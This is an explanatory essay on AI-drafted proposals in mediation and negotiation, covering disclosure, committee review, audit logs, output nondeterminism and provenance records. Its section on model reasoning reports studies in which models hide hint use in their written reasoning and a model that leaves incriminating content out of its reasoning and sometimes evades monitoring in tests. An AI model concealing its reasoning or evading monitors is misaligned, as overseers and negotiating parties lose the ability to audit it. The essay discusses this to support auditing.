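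Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, suggests that relying on machines can make mediators less independent. Mediators build trust and reduce uncertainty by giving the parties information. When there is too much data for people to read, mediators depend on machines to process it, and so share their influence with those machines and many other people. A rebel commander who trusts a mediator's summary may also be relying on a software company he doesn't know.

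CMI, a Finnish peace organisation, has set out ten principles for its own work, three of which bear on whether a mediator should review AI-generated proposals. Under CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, AI may support human decisions but not determine them, and people remain responsible at all times. Users must not treat AI outputs as neutral, complete or authoritative. CMI also seeks informed consent, so that the people involved can choose whether and how to use AI and keep control of their own dialogue.

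The first of these is a reason to have a human gatekeeper, but the need for consent limits what she may do in private, because the parties can't choose how she uses AI if she never mentions it. The principles leave open whether the parties must consent to each use or can agree once at the start. They also don't settle what happens when one party consents and the other refuses, which seems likely in talks between enemies.

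In *AI in peacebuilding and mediation*, a report on a workshop in Geneva, Giovanardi (2025) of CMI argues that organisations should be open about how AI tools inform their analysis and decisions. He also writes that AI can serve as a "neutral enabler" of collaboration, which is hard to reconcile with CMI's rule against treating AI output as neutral. A mediator who told the parties that a draft came from a "neutral enabler" would give it an authority it should not have under CMI's principles.

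### Private preparation or a labelled proposal

People who want a human mediator in charge still disagree about what the parties should see. Slaw's *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process*, a June 2026 column in a Canadian legal magazine, takes the more cautious position. Drawing on guidelines from the International Bar Association, it sorts eleven uses of AI by risk. It rates role-play for training as low risk, summarising anonymised documents as moderate, and mediator's proposals and settlement recommendations as high. It would allow AI to help with those proposals and recommendations only as private preparation.

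Review matters because the parties may see a compromise as neutral, or a settlement range as objective, just because a machine produced it. The range is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and the calculation may leave out what makes a case difficult, such as an ongoing business relationship or one side's need for an acknowledgement that can't be priced. A mediator who presents the result also lends it her own credibility, which depends on not having adopted either side's version of events.

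One argument for showing proposals with a label is that an AI's draft can influence a mediator even if she only reads it privately. Suppose the mediator in the bakery case reads the AI's draft at $9,100, puts it away and then works out a fair price herself. If she would have said $11,000 without the draft, she might now say $10,000, which would cost the builder $1,000. He couldn't challenge the AI's figure, because he would believe that the price came from an experienced mediator who had listened to him.

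Labelling the proposal would let him ask which documents the system used and who wrote the instructions. Labelling also fits CMI's principle of informed consent. The benefit Sebenius saw in computer models depends on disclosure too, because a party can't give way to an independent calculation without knowing that there is one. Sankary used some of this effect in the lease dispute when he told the parties that ChatGPT had produced a number but did not reveal it.

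Labelling proposals as AI-generated also has weaknesses. The same label could lead one party to trust a proposal too much (automation bias) and the other to trust it too little (algorithm aversion). Knowing where a number came from also doesn't stop it from influencing people. Psychologists have found that a number from a spinning wheel can anchor people's estimates even when they watched it spin. No one appears to have compared labelled and unlabelled AI proposals in real mediations.

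"AI-generated" is also a poor description of a draft that a mediator has edited. A more useful label on the bakery proposal would read, "An AI system drafted this from the contract, the emails and the inspection report. I changed the price and removed a clause." The builder would then know that the price was the mediator's judgment, and he could ask about the clause.

The two positions overlap. Slaw also recommends asking AI for a range of possible options for further discussion, and its strongest warning is against presenting AI proposals as neutral, fair or authoritative. A mediator could reasonably show the parties a labelled list of ways to fix the ventilation but withhold any AI-generated price, because people can add to a list of options but would mostly argue over a single figure.

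In either case, the mediator should disclose that she uses AI. Under Slaw's sample clause for the mediation agreement, the mediator may use AI for limited administrative, drafting or professional support and will review its output independently. The clause is a reasonable start, but the builder could sign it without realising that it might allow the mediator to use AI for a settlement price.

### The neutral as author

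A neutral party who selects AI-generated proposals becomes partly their author. This is not a reason to exclude neutrals from the review, since mediators have always written proposals of their own and the parties can still refuse. But an AI system makes it easy for a neutral to keep requesting proposals until it produces one that is convenient for them.

Suppose the prices in the AI's drafts are spread evenly between $9,000 and $14,000, and the mediator privately thinks that about $11,000 is right. One draft in five will be within $500 of her figure. The chance that at least one of n drafts is that close is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five drafts and nearly 99% for twenty. After twenty drafts, she can almost certainly present her own opinion as the AI's, and she may not notice that she is doing it. She could avoid this by deciding how many drafts to request before she reads any.

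Even a carefully worded request may not produce a neutral draft, because the longer or more forceful brief can still dominate it. Slaw advises mediators to vary their prompts and compare the results, but adds that they can't delegate neutrality to a tool. The parties could also approve the documents and instructions before the mediator runs the system. This would be closer to the MIT model, whose assumptions delegates could question. Getting approval would take time, though, and the lawyer would probably understand the instructions better than the builder.

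Consent does less to solve the problem of withheld proposals. A party can agree to let the mediator filter, but can't judge whether she filtered fairly without knowing what she left out. The parties could be allowed to request the full list. If they see it during the talks, the builder may find a discarded package at $14,000 and then refuse $11,000. If they must wait until after signing, they may learn of a better deal too late to get it. Any draft based on caucus notes could also reveal what the other side said in confidence.

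One way around this would be to run the system twice. The first run would use only documents both sides have seen, and either party could ask for all its output at any time before signing. The second would also use what the mediator learned in caucus. She would keep that output as private preparation, as Slaw recommends, and the parties would know it existed. The builder might still seize on a $14,000 package from the first run, but the lawyer would have the same list and could point to one at $9,000. The second run would probably produce the better proposals, but the parties would still have to rely on the mediator's account of them.

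## Should a committee review the proposals?

Parties who don't want to depend on one mediator's account of what she left out could have several people read the AI proposals. The bakery dispute is too small to justify the cost, but governments and large companies already have committees review important texts. The members could come from one side, from both sides or from outside the dispute.

| | Internal clearance group | Joint committee | Independent expert panel |
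|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Officials or managers from one side | People from both sides | Outside specialists |
| What it can know | Its own side's mandate and walk-away point | Whatever each side will tell the other | The technical subject and the documents it receives |
| Whom it serves | One principal | Two principals with opposed interests | Neither side, if both had a say in choosing it |
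| How it usually decides | Offices sign off, and a superior settles disputes | Both sides must agree | By majority or in a shared report, sometimes with dissents |

An internal group can see that a clause exceeds the mandate, and a panel of engineers can see that a ventilation specification won't work. But neither normally knows both sides' walk-away points, which a mediator may learn in her caucuses with each side.

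### Three reviewers and two voting rules

Suppose three people review each proposal independently. Each has a catch rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 10%, like the better reviewer in the earlier trade example.

If any one of three reviewers can veto a proposal, a flawed one gets through only when all three miss it. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of flawed proposals, that happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the committee catches 97.3% of them. But if each accepts 90% of sound proposals, all three accept a sound one only 72.9% of the time (0.9³), so the committee rejects 27.1% of sound proposals.

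If two of the three must object, the catch rate is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%. The same formula with 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.9 in place of 0.3 gives a false rejection rate of 2.8%. For the 200 proposals in the earlier example, 20 of them flawed, the averages are:

| What stops a proposal | Flawed stopped | Sound stopped | Flawed share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 14.0 | 18.0 | 3.6% |
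| Any one of three objects | 19.5 | 48.8 | 0.4% |
| Two of three object | 15.7 | 5.0 | 2.4% |

The two-of-three rule catches more flawed proposals than a single reviewer does and rejects fewer sound ones. Switching from that rule to a veto catches about four more flawed proposals but rejects about 44 more sound ones. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a flawed proposal does roughly 12 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

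Majority voting helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the flaws, though. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught 31% of the figures that didn't fit a definition. Three independent reviewers with that catch rate would stop about 23% of such errors under the two-of-three rule and 67% with a veto. A majority can also miss a flaw that only one member has the knowledge to recognize. If only the lawyer can tell that a section of the building code doesn't support the draft's claim, the engineer and the accountant will outvote her. A committee of specialists might do better to give each member a veto on her own subject and vote on everything else.

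### Reviewers who think alike

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is seldom true. Three lawyers from the same firm may overlook the same engineering problem. If all three paste the draft into the same chatbot before they vote, they may get the same wrong answer. A junior member may also wait to hear what the director thinks.

Suppose the three reviewers give a shared verdict on half of the proposals, with a single reviewer's error rates, and judge the rest independently. The veto's catch rate drops from 97.3% to 84%. Under the two-of-three rule, it drops from 78.4% to 74%, and the false rejection rate rises from 2.8% to 6.4%. The veto rejects fewer sound proposals than before (19%), but only because the extra reviewers add less. If the three always agree, the committee performs the same as one reviewer and costs three times as much.

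Members may also read less carefully because they expect someone else to find the errors. If that cut each member's catch rate to 40%, the two-of-three committee would catch 35% of flawed proposals, half as many as one careful reviewer would.

Members can protect some of their independence by writing down their verdicts before they talk. They could also agree to use different AI tools for checking, or none.

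### Clearance inside a government

Foreign ministries have long experience of getting many offices to approve one text. Under the U.S. State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures*, one "action office" is responsible for a document from start to finish. It consults widely but gives the right of clearance only to offices with a substantial interest. Those offices can't add further clearances without the action office's approval.

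An office can object to a proposal but can't veto it. If the two sides can't settle the matter, the action office must send both the proposal and the written dissent to someone senior to them. The action office can go ahead without an office that is merely slow. In an emergency it may skip normal clearance, but it takes responsibility for that and must promptly tell the offices it left out. These limits exist because if clearances become too burdensome, "the results can be as bad as if no coordination had been attempted".

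The rules haven't prevented long lists of clearances. In July 2025, senior officials defending job cuts at the department told reporters that some papers needed 40 or 50 clearances, according to Fox News (2025). The officials wanted a maximum of 12. If each office had a 2% chance of objecting to a sound document, the chance of at least one objection would be 55% with 40 offices and 22% with 12.

Too little coordination also causes trouble. According to *Rubio seeks to impose order at State Dept. as Republicans look ahead*, a November 2026 Reuters report in Arab News, Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that too many officials were making decisions or pushing policies without coordinating. He said significant decisions needed his approval or his deputy's. The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't link the problem to the plan for fewer clearances.

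American trade negotiators use standing committees. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) chairs two of them, one for senior civil servants and one for more senior officials, each with 21 member agencies, according to its *Interagency Role*. In January 2017, when there were 20 agencies, USTR reported that all decisions required consensus and that it negotiated agreement on about 285 policy papers and negotiating documents a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* describes the interagency body as an advisory one that the Trade Representative must consult, which suggests that requiring consensus was a working practice and did not give agencies a legal veto.

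A large committee can reach consensus on five or six documents a week, but an AI system could produce 285 drafts in an afternoon. Somebody would have to choose which drafts the committee sees. That person would be a gatekeeper too, but probably wouldn't be called one or scrutinized as one.

### More readers, more leaks

Every extra reader could also leak the text. If 200 people can open a draft and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

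The European Commission ran into this problem while negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade deal with the United States, for the EU's member states. The Commission routinely sent those states reports on each round, including details of its tactics. In the summer of 2015, the German newsroom Correctiv released more than 100 secret documents. Inside U.S. Trade's *Brussels To Curtail Member States' Electronic Access To TTIP Information* reported that Washington had issued a rebuke and that Brussels planned to share less electronically. According to a news article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, the Commission explained that the documents had ended up in the databases of national parliaments, where "hundreds of people" had uncontrolled access.

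Trade commissioner Cecilia Malmström then restricted the detailed report on the tenth round to a reading room in Brussels. Correctiv still obtained a copy of an official report on that round, and *TTIP-Leak* (Orosz, 2015) presented it to the public. Germany's economics ministry called the restriction "counterproductive", according to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*.

That December, the Commission and the United States agreed to let members of national parliaments read the negotiating documents in secure rooms in their own countries, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016) describes. Under the rules of the Council of the EU, a member state could lose its supply of documents if someone traced a leak to it, though its readers could still read them in Brussels.

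We can't tell from one leak whether reading rooms reduce leaks overall, but they clearly make reading harder for people entitled to read. A committee that reviews AI proposals would also hold material more revealing than a report on a finished round, because its files would include concessions its side had considered and dropped. American law recognises a similar danger. *19 U.S.C. Chapter 12* lets trade advisory committees meet in private and keep documents from the public when disclosure would seriously compromise bargaining positions.

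### What a veto does in a joint committee

Members of a joint committee have to worry about each other as well as the press. Suppose the bakery's owner and the builder each appoint one person, and either appointee can veto an AI proposal. The system suggests four settlements, which would cost the owner $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. She would pay up to $14,000, so her representative honestly vetoes only the $15,000 settlement. The builder can now guess that her limit lies between $13,000 and $15,000, and he has good reason to hold out for $13,000.

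Her representative could hide her limit by also vetoing the $11,000 and $13,000 settlements. But the veto would then be a bargaining move, and it would remove deals she would have accepted.

If both sides do this, they may together veto every proposal. In the supply contract example, companies A and B would each accept any package worth at least 40, and four of the six packages were good candidates. Suppose each company's representative vetoes everything worth less than 65 to her own side. A's representative vetoes P3 and P4, and B's vetoes P1 and P2. The committee then reports that the AI system found no acceptable deal, even though it had found four.

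Honest vetoes reveal even more when drafts are easy to produce. If the builder knows only that the owner's limit is somewhere between $8,000 and $16,000, he can ask for a draft at $12,000 and see whether she vetoes it. Each honest response halves the range, so after four drafts he would know her limit to within $500. Secret ballots don't help when there are only two sides, because if a proposal fails and your side didn't object, the other side did.

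Adding a neutral chair with a deciding vote would remove the veto, but the chair would then settle every disagreement. The parties would again be relying on one neutral person, though two advocates would sit with her.

### Joint fact-finding

A joint committee works better when its members investigate facts instead of judging deals. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* defines joint fact-finding as a process in which the parties jointly identify the technical questions, commission studies from experts they all trust, and evaluate the results. Susskind writes in *Building Consensus* that most efforts to resolve environmental disputes begin this way. Training slides by the Consensus Building Institute (2007), a mediation organisation, list joint fact-finding separately from expert panels and peer review, where the parties ask outsiders for an answer. The difference can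 be small in practice, since the parties may help choose the outsiders and write the questions put to them.

*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) describes three American cases, including one in San Jose, California, where a plan to control flooding on the Guadalupe River led to a threatened lawsuit. The parties had different levels of technical knowledge, so they nominated experts to a subcommittee, which identified where the science was and wasn't settled. Within seven months, the subcommittee had reported back and the full group had agreed on a plan. The public bodies behind the project paid for one of the consultants, but he answered to the whole group.

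A case in Maine went less smoothly. Residents of four towns suspected that a paper mill, which employed about 35% of local workers, was causing cancer. The parties struggled to find an epidemiologist they all trusted, because some candidates hadn't fully disclosed their interests. They then disagreed about whether to study the rate of cancer or its cause, and settled on the rate. They couldn't agree on what the results meant, and neither could the peer reviewers they consulted.

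The technical subcommittee eventually issued a report that nine of its ten members supported, and the tenth explained his concerns in a letter. If he had held a veto, the subcommittee might have published nothing. The process never established whether there was a cancer cluster, but it led to free health screening and other preventive measures.

The third case involved an independent panel. Earlier talks about farmers' water use in California had collapsed, and the agencies faced a deadline in 1998. The parties could nominate panellists and helped frame the questions at a one-day meeting. The preparation beforehand allowed the five scientists on the panel to deliberate for only two and a half days. Technical advisers aligned with the various interests also took part. The panel's report recommended incentives for saving water rather than prescribed practices, and it helped shape a programme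 that a wide range of parties accepted.

Karl and colleagues advocate joint fact-finding and chose these cases as examples of success. They acknowledge that other attempts may have gone worse. None of the cases involved AI, and all were public disputes in which the parties could discuss the evidence openly.

Diplomats have also used technical groups in multilateral talks. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect nuclear tests. The group ran international trials for years before governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Political disagreement delayed the treaty, so those twenty years are a poor measure of how fast experts can work. But experts from rival states could cooperate on detection while their governments still disagreed about a ban. Leaked earthquake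 readings would not have revealed any government's walk-away point.

Fact-finding that takes months is too slow to repeat for each AI draft, but the parties could do it once, before they ask for any drafts. In the bakery dispute, a ventilation engineer acceptable to both sides would probably find that the owner's electrician had cut the cable to the fan. The mediator could put that finding into the prompt and reject any draft that contradicts it. She should also include a list of what remains in dispute, as the Maine group did for its discussions, so that the model doesn't present a contested claim as settled.

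### Capture and unusual ideas

Supporters of committees can argue that people trust a text more when they helped approve it, and that several members notice more than one person would. The California panel offers some support for both claims. A committee should also be harder for one side to capture than a single gatekeeper.

Whether a committee is harder to slant than a single gatekeeper depends on its voting rule. If any member can veto a package, one who favours company A could keep packages from B, just as the slanted gatekeeper did. If two of three members must object, A would need two allies. A veto makes bad proposals harder to approve, but it also makes good ones easier to block.

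Committees may also reject sound proposals because they are unusual. Suppose each reviewer rejects 10% of ordinary sound proposals but 40% of sound but unusual ones, such as paying for part of a fan with a year of free bread. If any one of three independent reviewers could veto a proposal, they would stop 78% of the unusual ones. Under the two-of-three rule they would stop 35%, slightly fewer than a single reviewer would. The 40% is invented, and no experiment appears to have measured how committees treat unusual AI proposals. But a reviewer who can veto an idea without having to defend the decision has little reason to risk approving it.

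To avoid losing such ideas, a committee could borrow from the State Department's treatment of dissent and pass a proposal on with the objection attached, so that the negotiators see both. It would also help to put one named person in charge of each proposal, as the department does with its action office. Otherwise, when a bad clause gets through, every member can blame the others who approved it.

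### Checking facts and mandate only

A committee could have the narrower task of checking whether a proposal is accurate and within the negotiator's mandate, without deciding whether it is a good deal. The U.S. State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* contains rules of this kind for treaties and other international agreements. Negotiators need further clearance before making a proposal that goes beyond their authorisation. Lawyers must clear substantive changes to the draft before the parties reach a definitive agreement. The request for authority must disclose any commitment of money beyond the approved budget. Before anyone signs a text in two languages, a language officer normally certifies that both versions have the same meaning.

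These officials can still raise policy objections elsewhere in the department's process. But most of the checks are easy to apply to AI proposals. Reviewers can confirm that cited rules exist and support the text, that the figures add up, and that the clauses don't contradict each other.

A joint committee or expert panel can check a proposal's facts for both sides, because correcting a factual error, such as a citation to a code section that doesn't exist, doesn't reveal what either side would accept. Only a lawyer's own side should check whether a price exceeds her mandate, and it should report the result privately, because the other side could learn a great deal from that objection about what her side would accept.

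Requiring a checkable reason for each objection makes it harder to use a veto as a bargaining tactic, but doesn't rule it out. A party that dislikes a price could keep demanding more evidence about the cost of fans. The committee could set a deadline, after which the proposal goes forward marked "not fully checked". Members could also present disagreements about merit as disagreements about fact, for instance by disputing which past contracts are comparable. The committee should then report both views, as the Maine group did with its cancer figures.

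A committee with a narrow remit will also pass some bad deals. Package P1 in the supply contract leaves B with little more than its walk-away point, but it could still be accurate in every detail and within both companies' mandates, in which case the committee would be right to pass it.

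## What should the record of shown and withheld proposals contain?

A committee that checks only facts and mandate could approve P1, and company B would sign it without learning that four other packages existed. B could find out later only if somebody had kept an *audit trail*, a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the AI system generated, what the gatekeeper did with it, what each party saw and what they decided.

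According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, people seldom record negotiations today, and using AI could make them easier to trace and audit. The article also warns that an AI system may capture something a negotiator disclosed informally to build trust, which someone could exploit later.

### Four questions and twelve fields

An investigator who looks into a deal will want to know what the system generated and from what inputs, who stopped or changed a proposal and why, what each party saw and when, and what the party did next. A log with twelve fields can record all of this.

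| Field | What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every document and note the system received, and who supplied it | What did the system generate, and from what? |
| Prompt | The full wording, including any standing instructions | What did the system generate, and from what? |
| Model | The dated version as well as the product name | What did the system generate, and from what? |
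| Settings | Randomness, length limits, access to web search | What did the system generate, and from what? |
| Candidates | The full text of every proposal, numbered | What did the system generate, and from what? |
| Reviewer | Name, role and employer | Who stopped or changed it, and why? |
| Decision | Passed, edited, moved or withheld, for each candidate | Who stopped or changed it, and why? |
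| Reason | A sentence for each decision, including decisions to pass | Who stopped or changed it, and why? |
| Edits | The wording before and after | Who stopped or changed it, and why? |
| Recipients | Who received which version, in what order and with what label | What did each party see, and when? |
| Time | When the system wrote each proposal, the reviewer decided and the party opened it | What did each party see, and when? |
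| Response | Accepted, rejected, countered or ignored | What did the party do next? |

The recorded inputs would show an investigator that the bakery's lawyer supplied forty pages and the builder supplied three emails. If the AI had been told never to suggest a price cut, only the prompt would reveal it, because the AI would not have drafted a price cut for anyone to reject. The timestamps could show that the mediator opened the AI's draft at 10:05 and wrote down what she called her own price at 10:40.

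*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar record for organisations that build or deploy AI systems. The log lists human decisions and technical events in a single sequence. Each decision entry includes an owner, a rationale, any conditions and references to supporting documents, so investigators do not have to search old emails for them.

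In one of their scenarios, a hospital uses an AI system to draft notes on patients' visits. After a series of delayed follow-ups, investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any changes. A negotiation log could show how often a gatekeeper does the same. If she spent 20 seconds on each of the last 60 drafts and passed them all unedited, she has probably stopped reading them.

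### The log for the six packages

Suppose companies A and B hire a facilitator to run the AI system for their supply contract, and she favours A. On 3 March she gives it both companies' requirements and last year's contract, and asks for six packages. The log records her prompt, the model's dated version and its settings. The system saves six candidates at 10:02. The facilitator finishes her review at 10:31, having edited nothing, and sends P1 and P6 to both companies at 10:40. The rest of the log looks like this:

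| Package | Worth to A | Worth to B | Decision | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 80 | 45 | Passed | Meets both sides' requirements | Both accept |
| P2 | 70 | 60 | Withheld | Delivery schedule is complicated | None |
| P3 | 60 | 70 | Withheld | Too similar to P2 | None |
| P4 | 45 | 80 | Withheld | A would refuse it | None |
| P5 | 55 | 50 | Withheld | P2 is better for both | None |
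| P6 | 85 | 30 | Passed | Gives the parties a choice | B rejects |

The rows for P1 and P6 show nothing wrong on their own. The facilitator offered two packages, and B rejected one and accepted the other, which was worth more to B than its walk-away point of 40.

The explanations in the other four rows look worse on closer reading, though each might satisfy someone who read it alone. P2 really is better for both companies than P5, but the facilitator withheld P2 as well. She rejected P3 because it resembled a package that nobody saw. A's walk-away point is also 40, so A had no reason to refuse P4.

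The numbers support the same conclusion. Among the packages both companies could accept, the one she showed gives A 80 and B 45. The four she withheld average 57.5 for A and 65 for B. The package she showed therefore gives A 22.5 more than the withheld average and B 20 less.

The even-handed gatekeeper in the earlier example passed P1 to P4, which average 63.75 for each company, and withheld P5, worth 55 to A and 50 to B. Her filtering raised the average for both companies.

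The comparison has to leave out packages that either side would refuse, because a gatekeeper could use them to hide bias. Suppose the facilitator had shown P1 and, instead of P6, a package worth 95 to B but only 20 to A. The two packages shown would average 70 for B, more than the 65 for those withheld, although A would never have agreed to the package worth 95 to B.

A real log would rarely contain such exact values. The system might estimate them from what each company had said, and the companies might have exaggerated. B could score the packages itself after the deal, but by then it might have a complaint to support. The log should therefore include the estimates available at the time and their sources.

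### One gap and ten rounds

A single gap proves little, because a facilitator who picked one of the five acceptable packages at random would pick A's favourite one time in five. The actual facilitator might also have had a good reason that she explained badly. For example, P2's delivery schedule may have failed the year before.

Suppose the same facilitator handles ten rounds of talks between these companies and that, if she is honest, her selection is equally likely to lean towards either company in any round. An honest facilitator's selections would lean towards A in at least seven rounds about 17% of the time, so seven would hardly be suspicious. They would lean towards A in at least nine rounds only about 1% of the time.

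That calculation treats the rounds as independent. If A's warehouse can take only small deliveries, the same legitimate reason could rule out B's favourite packages every time. Even among 100 honest facilitators, an auditor would expect about one to make choices that favour A in nine or more rounds by chance. A pattern like this justifies reading the facilitator's reasons closely and asking her about them, but it doesn't show that she meant to help A.

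Comparing the shown and withheld packages can also miss a slant that comes from the model. If the system writes six packages that all favour A and the facilitator shows the parties a fair sample of them, the two groups will look alike. An auditor would have to examine the inputs and the prompt, or see what other models produce from them.

### Why the system should write the list first

If the facilitator compiles the list of candidates after reading them, she can leave some out. If she left out P2, P3 and P4, P5 would be the only withheld package that both companies could accept. B would then appear to have lost 5 instead of 20 because of her choice.

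The system should therefore number and save every candidate before it displays any of them. Similarly, scientists who *preregister* a study commit to a method before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that this works only because the data don't exist yet. The facilitator should likewise enter her reasons before the companies respond, so that she can't adjust those reasons to fit the outcome.

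A complete list still won't reveal *private re-prompting*. The facilitator could try different prompts in a chatbot on her phone until she found one that produced packages favourable to A. She could then enter that prompt once in the official system and approve every package it produced. The log would accurately show one prompt, six candidates and nothing withheld.

Thomas and colleagues describe the same trick in research. A researcher keeps rewording the instructions to an AI system until it produces the effect he wants, then reports only the final wording. Anyone who reruns that wording may get a similar result, which appears to confirm the finding.

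In *LLMography*, Bousmah (2026) proposes documenting entire conversations between people and AI systems, including the suggestions people rejected. His prototype's reports warn that the analysis may be incomplete if someone edited the conversation or used other AI tools. A log can't capture the use of other tools because it covers only the system it is attached to.

Some precautions would make private re-prompting harder. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) recommends that researchers register their prompts in advance and document every later change. The companies could approve the prompt before the facilitator runs it, though she may have tuned it before seeking their approval. They could also ask her to sign a statement that she used no other AI tool, so that if she lied, she could not claim that nobody had asked.

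An auditor could also run the logged prompt on a different model. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 ways of setting up an analysis on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. About 73% of the time, a setup that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model released. If the facilitator's prompt favours A only on the model she chose, the auditor should ask how she arrived at that prompt.

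This test isn't reliable, because about a quarter of the false effects carried over. Models may also write different packages for innocent reasons, and a facilitator who knew which model the auditor would use could tune her prompt to both models.

### Why an auditor can't just run the prompt again

Saving the prompt and the model's name is not enough to reproduce the proposals, because the same prompt can produce different text. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At 0, the model should always choose the likeliest word, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post about this work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs.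 They matched for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then diverged.

According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is that the load on the server keeps changing. The server processes requests in batches, and a different batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly affects the total. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

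A model given the same prompt twice can produce answers that differ in ways that matter. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions based on real two-party cases to leading models of the time, with temperature set to 0. The models sometimes gave different answers about which party should win when asked the identical question more than once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites evidence that variation increases with the length of the output, so a ten-page agreement should be harder to reproduce than a settlement figure.

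An auditor who reruns the bakery prompt and gets $10,500 therefore hasn't shown that anyone falsified the $9,100 in the log. The log has to contain the original text. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends that researchers archive raw outputs, partly because suppliers can change a commercial model without telling users.

The model may eventually become unavailable. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a schedule under which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 would shut down in April 2027. A supply contract can easily outlast both versions, and a dispute over it may start years after the model that drafted it was shut down.

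OpenAI also scheduled the end of its stored, reusable prompts for 30 November 2026. A log that only linked to such a prompt would lose the prompt's wording after that date. The parties could avoid some of these problems by using an open model and keeping a copy of it, although its outputs can still vary.

### What the model's reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The log can't simply include this as the explanation for a proposal, because it may leave out what determined the proposal. Suppose the model that proposed $9,100 wrote that it had taken the midpoint of similar settlements. The $9,000 in the mediator's caucus notes might still have determined the price.

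Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review experiments that tested for this kind of omission. In one, researchers added a hint suggesting an answer to a question. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues argue against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks, though they cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

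Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found that they acknowledged such hints 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The log should keep the reasoning if the supplier makes it available, because the explanation that comes with the proposal may leave out more.

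Newer models may not be easier to audit by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the September release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so these results don't show that it misleads ordinary users. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

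Written reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model may need to write out the steps to calculate the cost of a ten-year payment plan, but it probably doesn't need to write out any steps to adopt the owner's description of a broken fan.

An auditor can test a suspected influence directly by changing one input. In the bakery case, she could run the prompt 50 times with the caucus notes and 50 times without them. If removing the notes raised the average price from $9,200 to $11,000, they affected the model's proposals, whatever appears in its written reasoning. She needs many runs because the outputs vary, and she has to do them before the supplier retires the model.

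Even then, she would learn about the model's tendencies but could not be certain what produced a particular draft. The log also doesn't establish why the facilitator withheld P2, since people, too, can give reasons that aren't their real ones. Ojewale and colleagues note more generally that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### Provenance standards and argument graphs

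In computer science, the *provenance* of a piece of data is the history of how it was produced. The main standard for recording it is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). As *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains, PROV describes provenance using entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Package P2 would be an entity, writing it would be an activity, and the model and the facilitator would be agents. If the log followed PROV, Companies A and B could read it with different software.

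*PROV-AGENT* extends the standard to cover AI systems' prompts, responses and decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that the record of an AI-influenced decision should link the decision to what came before and after it, which an isolated log of prompts can't do.

Neither PROV nor this extension fully covers filtering. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) finds that existing schemes focus on model calls or AI agents' actions and omit the user's assessment of the output. Bousmah notes that general provenance standards don't specify how to represent accepted suggestions and rejected alternatives. The parties would have to add the decision and reason fields themselves.

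Reasons are the hardest part to standardise. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), PROV cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. An *argument graph* can record contradictions by drawing each argument as a point and each attack on it as an arrow. In a widely used version by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments they attack, and repeats both steps with what remains.

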